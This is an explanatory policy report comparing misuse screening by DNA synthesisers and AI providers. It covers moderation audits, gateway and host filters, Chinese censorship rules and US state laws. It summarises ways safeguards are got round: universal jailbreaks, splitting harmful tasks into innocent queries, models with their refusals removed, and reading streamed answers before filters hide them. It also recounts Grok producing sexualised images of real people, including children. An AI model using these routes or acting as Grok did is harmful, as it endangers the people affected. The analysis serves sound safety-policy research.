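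RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that vetting costs €100 per flagged order, while noting that some companies now put it at $20. It projects that screeners will flag 0.5–4% of orders if Europe adopts new rules, and will release 95–99% of the flagged orders after review. At €100 per flag, review would add between €0.50 and €4 to the average order. A DNA company can absorb that cost much more easily than an AI provider could, since a chat turn may sell for a cent.

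The new rules would cause more false alarms. Companies that now screen voluntarily reject fewer than 0.001% of orders, but RAND expects them to wrongly reject 0.01–0.11% once legal risk makes them more cautious. Liability for AI misuse could raise flag rates in a similar way.

Experts estimate that about 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report arguing for mandatory screening. The reasons are partly economic. Diggans and Leproust wrote that companies with thin margins or few orders had strong reasons not to screen. But screening is a small share of costs for makers of long or complex sequences, as it is for the provider of an expensive AI model. The law also matters, because many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen, as Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding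 Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Short pieces of DNA have also often escaped screening. American guidance from 2010 set a lower limit of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Battelle's *Why Screen Sequences 200 bp at a Time?* explains that checking shorter stretches produces more matches, probably including more false ones, which are slow and expensive to sort through. Battelle sells screening software, but Diggans and Leproust describe the same concern. Someone could exploit the gap by ordering many short pieces and joining them in a laboratory, much as an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking queries. Diggans and Leproust proposed that suppliers compute what a customer could assemble from the pieces, then screen the result.

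DNA suppliers that screen orders don't all handle them the same way. In June 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, ordered DNA containing some smallpox virus sequence for use in virus tests. The first supplier flagged the order and made NIST complete a customer check. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers, and the process varied among them.

Free screening software hasn't closed these gaps, because a company still needs people to handle flagged orders and has to decide how much checking is enough. Nearly all the DNA suppliers and customers whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said uncertainty about this was the biggest cost of screening. Suppliers didn't know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders would trigger a flag or what paperwork would clear it.

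## Audits and incidents: where screening is missing

NIST compared DNA suppliers by sending each the same order. Outsiders can compare AI services in much the same way, by sending the same statements through different routes and reading the answers. An audit like this can show that two answers differ, but not whether a classifier, the model's training or a hidden instruction caused the difference.

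### The same statements on the web and through an API

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 during one week in October 2025. They submitted every statement through both each company's chat site and its API, the channel that developers' software uses. The set had 20 statements on each of five subjects: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and a mixed group that included violence, drugs and crime.

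For the study's main finding, GPT-4o compared each model's web and API answers to the same statement and picked the more moderated one, counting refusals, warnings and evasive replies as moderation. It picked the web answer in 18% of pairs for both models, and the API answer in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. It rated most pairs as equal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of the researchers also judged the pairs. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge thought unequal, and in which direction.

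| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All the judges' results point in the same direction, but the size of the gap varies widely between judges. On GPT-4o's counts, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as Gemini's about one time in eight, and one as uneven as ChatGPT's nearly half the time. The team also scored each answer separately with a classifier, which flagged 89% of Gemini's API answers and 78% of its web answers. It flagged far more of ChatGPT's web answers than its API answers, but the web answers were about twice as long and so had more room for a warning.

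The audit provides little evidence about misuse screening. Many of the statements only express opinions, and the researchers included no harmless ones for comparison. On violence, drugs and crime, the subjects closest to misuse, GPT-4o more often picked Gemini's API answer as the moderated one. The API clearly had some filter of its own, because it blocked every attempt to use Gemini as another judge, with safety as the stated reason.

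If the gap between web and API is real, computing costs probably don't explain it, since each company would pay about the same to screen a query on either route. Reputation is a more plausible explanation, because an embarrassing answer on ChatGPT carries OpenAI's name, while an answer from the API usually appears in another company's product. In its *CSAM guidance*, on child sexual abuse material, OpenAI tells developers that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law. This would fit the fourth prediction, that providers screen less where they bear less of the harm, but the evidence is weak.

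### The same statements in 13 languages

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues ran an earlier and much larger audit, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models, using 1,118 statements in 13 languages, and used VPNs to send queries from 12 countries. They reached the commercial models only through APIs.

The audit doesn't show less screening in less widely used languages, though fixed costs give some reason to expect it, since the cost of labelled examples is spread over fewer queries. Its classifiers marked 34% of answers to Zulu prompts as moderated, compared with 28% for German and 22% for Portuguese. The researchers speculate that the models have seen little Zulu and err on the side of caution.

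More moderation doesn't necessarily mean more protection, since most of the moderated Zulu answers were hedged or evasive rather than outright refusals. Outright refusals made up about 9% of all answers in Zulu, 13% in German and about 7% in English, so the refusal rate doesn't follow the size of the language either.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33% against an average of 30%, but OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, so its figure comes from DeepSeek, Grok and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Haiku was the most heavily moderated model in the study. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its answers to statements about German politics when the query came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and 29% when it came from Brazil, a difference that Google's computing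 cost can't explain.

Moderated answers were also shorter, with a median length of 398 characters against 906 for the others, and they arrived in 3.3 seconds rather than 6. The researchers suggest that early filters may save the computing needed for a full answer. But short answers take less time anyway, so the timing doesn't show that a separate filter was running.

### Hosts and gateways

Hosts of open-weight models offer a more direct test of the third prediction, that screening is thin where hosts compete on price. These hosts don't inherit the developer's screening. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some businesses would have to add safeguards to match those on its own API.

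Together AI, a large host, lets its customers decide whether to screen. Its *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) says a customer can have a guard model check any of more than 100 open-weight models by adding one setting to a request. In July 2025 the company added another guard model that customers can turn on the same way. Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025) advertises a response time of 8 milliseconds, a delay few users would notice.

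The price of screening could still put customers off. Together AI lists the guard model *Llama Guard 4 12B* at 20 cents per million tokens, although it doesn't offer the model on its serverless API. Screening the short chat turn used earlier would cost about a fortieth of a cent, which is as much as the turn itself costs on a model at the same price, so screening would double the bill. If the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues measured on OpenRouter held for such a large increase, a host that screened everything this way and passed on the cost would lose about half its volume. Building a probe would be much better for the host, because it adds only about 1% to the cost.

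Many developers buy from gateways, companies that resell access to many models through one account. One gateway, NanoGPT, sells screening as an extra. A developer who wants a check adds a header to the request, and NanoGPT runs the input through a moderation model before sending it on. If the check blocks the request, the developer pays only for the check. If the moderation service is down, NanoGPT refuses the request. The feature doesn't check the model's answers, and customers who pay without an account can't use it.

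An optional screen helps developers who worry about misuse by their app's users, but it doesn't stop a developer, or anyone else with an API key, who plans to misuse the model and leaves the screen off. This is true even when the screen is free, as it is at LaoZhang AI, a small gateway that passes text to OpenAI's free moderation endpoint.

OpenRouter screens every request for child sexual abuse material, and no privacy setting turns this off. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenRouter's data policy doesn't mention any general screen for weapons, hacking or fraud. For some models, OpenRouter or the host may keep prompts and answers to prevent abuse, but customers can exclude those models in their privacy settings.

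OpenRouter could probably afford to do more screening. It already runs a model over a small sample of prompts to sort them by subject for its public rankings. It also gives customers a 1% discount on all purchases if they let it use their prompts and answers to improve its product. Anthropic's final screening system costs about 1% of the cost of serving. A gateway like OpenRouter can't use a probe, but a cheap text classifier might cost no more than the discount.

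When a gateway passes a query to Claude or GPT, the developer's own classifiers still run, so screening is missing mostly for open-weight models. Developers of closed models can also pressure gateways to screen. Electron Hub, another small gateway, moderates content partly to comply with its AI providers' policies. A gateway that lost access to the leading closed models would lose many of its customers, so its potential loss from a harmful query can be substantial even if no victim sues.

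These practices fit the third prediction, but they don't show that price competition causes them. Meta has far more money than a small host, yet its *Moderations* describes a similar arrangement for the Llama API, where developers can call guard models separately. Meta may also run other checks of its own. The industry seems to treat general screening as the app developer's job, even where cost isn't much of an obstacle.

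A proper test would send the same harmful requests to every host of one open-weight model and compare the results with the hosts' prices. It needn't cost much. Lipphardt and colleagues spent €5,104 collecting and classifying their 700,000 answers, or about 0.7 cents each.

### Models that people run themselves

The sixth prediction, that nobody screens queries where users run the model themselves, is almost true by definition. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards to such a model or withdraw access after releasing it.

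People have also published thousands of modified versions of open-weight models with the trained refusals weakened or removed. These versions comply with about 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for the originals. The language audit by Lipphardt and colleagues included an uncensored model, WizardLM, for comparison. Their classifier marked 13% of its answers as evasive or hedged, compared with an average of 54%.

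About 27% of DeepSeek V3's answers through the company's API were hedged or evasive, compared with 23% when the researchers ran the same model on their own machines. Outright refusals were about equally rare. The abstract mistakenly gives the local version the higher rate, but the detailed results consistently put the API higher. At least for statements of this kind, downloading DeepSeek V3 removed only a small part of its moderation, and the rest came from the model's training.

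When a developer can't screen queries, it can still decide what to release. Before publishing its open-weight models, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It released the model after concluding that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. That reasoning only works while open-weight models are behind the frontier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's blog, two recent Chinese open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

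The Institute has also studied whether developers can make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. In October 2026 it reported that this worked well for models of proteins, but that further training might undo the effect. Filtering is a fixed cost, and users can't simply switch it off.

### Differences between companies and kinds of harm

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems, partly by trying to break their safeguards. Its staff found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, but the effort required varied widely. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get biological misuse answers from one and over 7 hours from the other.

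Greater capability alone doesn't explain why the newer model was better protected. Across models in a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money companies put into them and which models they choose to give the best ones. Cost may still be part of the explanation, since building a good screen takes expensive engineers, but this points to fixed costs and company priorities rather than the marginal cost of checking another query.

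Protection also varies by type of harm. Companies defend best against biological misuse, and the Institute found safeguards in other areas much easier to break. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason the Institute gives is that harmful requests are easier to block when few people have a legitimate use for the answer. Another reason, based on the fourth prediction, is that a biological attack traced to a named model could ruin its developer, while scams are rarely traced to a model.

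These findings are a year old, and attackers have improved since. In February 2026 the Institute published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The findings are still better evidence about misuse than the two audits of sensitive statements, because the Institute's testers were trying to get dangerous help.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In the last days of 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies. Most showed women in bikinis or underwear, but some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

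xAI did have rules and some filters. Its policy banned sexualised images of children and pornographic images of real people, and most of the public replies stopped short of full nudity. But the company had also chosen to allow more than its rivals did. In August 2025 it had added a "spicy" mode for adult material to its image and video generator.

X first responded on January 9, 2026, by limiting image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained open to everyone. By then, several governments were demanding action. Indonesia and Malaysia soon blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reporters could still get such pictures from the separate app afterwards.

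Neither xAI nor Musk blamed the cost of filtering. Musk accused the critics of wanting an excuse for censorship. The cost would have been small for a company that could afford to generate the images. The Llama Guard model that Together lists at 20 cents per million tokens can read images as well as text. If a picture and the request for it came to 2,000 tokens, checking 3 million such pairs would have cost about $1,200. An off-the-shelf guard model would have missed some of the images and wrongly blocked some swimwear advertisements, so $1,200 isn't the price of a good solution.

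A better explanation is that xAI wanted some of the traffic that a stricter filter would have blocked. In terms of the decision rule, xAI lost nothing or even gained from many of these queries until governments intervened. Its expected loss then rose sharply, and it tightened its filters within days, although the cost of computing had not changed. This is the clearest support so far for the fourth prediction.

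The people in the photographs hadn't requested them and had no contract with xAI through which to object. The wider problem was already growing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that the charity assessed in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse, some on mainstream websites.

Earlier audits of text answers gave little warning. On statements about sexuality in Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54% of its answers, nearly twice as many as xAI's Grok 2. But GPT-4.1 moderated only 7%, so Grok wasn't the most permissive model.

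### Chinese chatbots

China requires filtering by law. Its 2023 Interim Measures forbid AI services offered to the public in mainland China from generating illegal content, which includes political material as well as the kinds of misuse discussed here.

The current technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company may offer a chatbot. Providers must check what users type. They must also test that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should. The standard makes no exception for cheap models, whose screening overhead is highest.

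The best evidence on compliance predates the standard. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each one 80 politically sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and repeated the whole set five times. Unlike the other audits, they could tell a separate filter from a refusal by the model itself, because they read the data passing between the chatbot and the browser.

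| Chatbot | Questions that a filter blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

All five had filters on both questions and answers, but used them very unevenly. Doubao's low figure doesn't prove that its owner, ByteDance, was breaking the rules, because the model may have refused or avoided many of the questions without a filter. Most question filters blocked the same questions every time, but answer filters were less consistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers were filtered at least once, only 29 had their answers filtered in all five rounds.

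Filtering answers is also an expensive way to comply. About 79% of Baidu's blocks came after the company had paid to generate some or all of the answer. DeepSeek and Qwen often sent nearly the whole answer to the user's computer before hiding it, so a user with some technical skill could still read it.

These companies had little money to spare for each query. Ablove and colleagues note that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek still screened its chatbot. Companies that don't comply lose the right to operate, so they will pay for screening even if it costs more than generating the answer. In July 2023, the authorities reportedly ordered two AI services to close for failing to meet legal requirements.

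The Chinese rules don't apply to a model that someone downloads. DeepSeek's API moderated 41% of its answers to religious statements about China, while the copy on the researchers' own machines moderated about 24%. The study covers only political censorship, and a filter that reliably catches questions about Tiananmen Square may be bad at recognising requests for malware.

### State laws in America

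California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them requires companies to screen queries. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a developer could face a penalty for switching off its classifiers only if it had promised in its framework to run them.

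New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Illinois law adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could discover that a promised screen isn't working, which outsiders have found hard to do.

The thresholds exempt most of the companies with the weakest reasons to screen. In California and New York, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes small models. A host that runs another company's open-weight model generally isn't a developer under the law because it didn't train the model, and gateways and home users are excluded for the same reason.

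The biggest developers have the most dangerous models, which is a reason to start with them, but according to the theory they would also screen without being told to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. The list includes Amazon and Microsoft, which also host other companies' models, but no independent host such as Together.

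Fines are small compared with the cost of screening at scale. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A provider with a billion queries a day would spend that much in 20 days on a screen costing $0.00005 per query. The fine alone would give the provider little reason to screen, though an investigation might do much more damage to its reputation.
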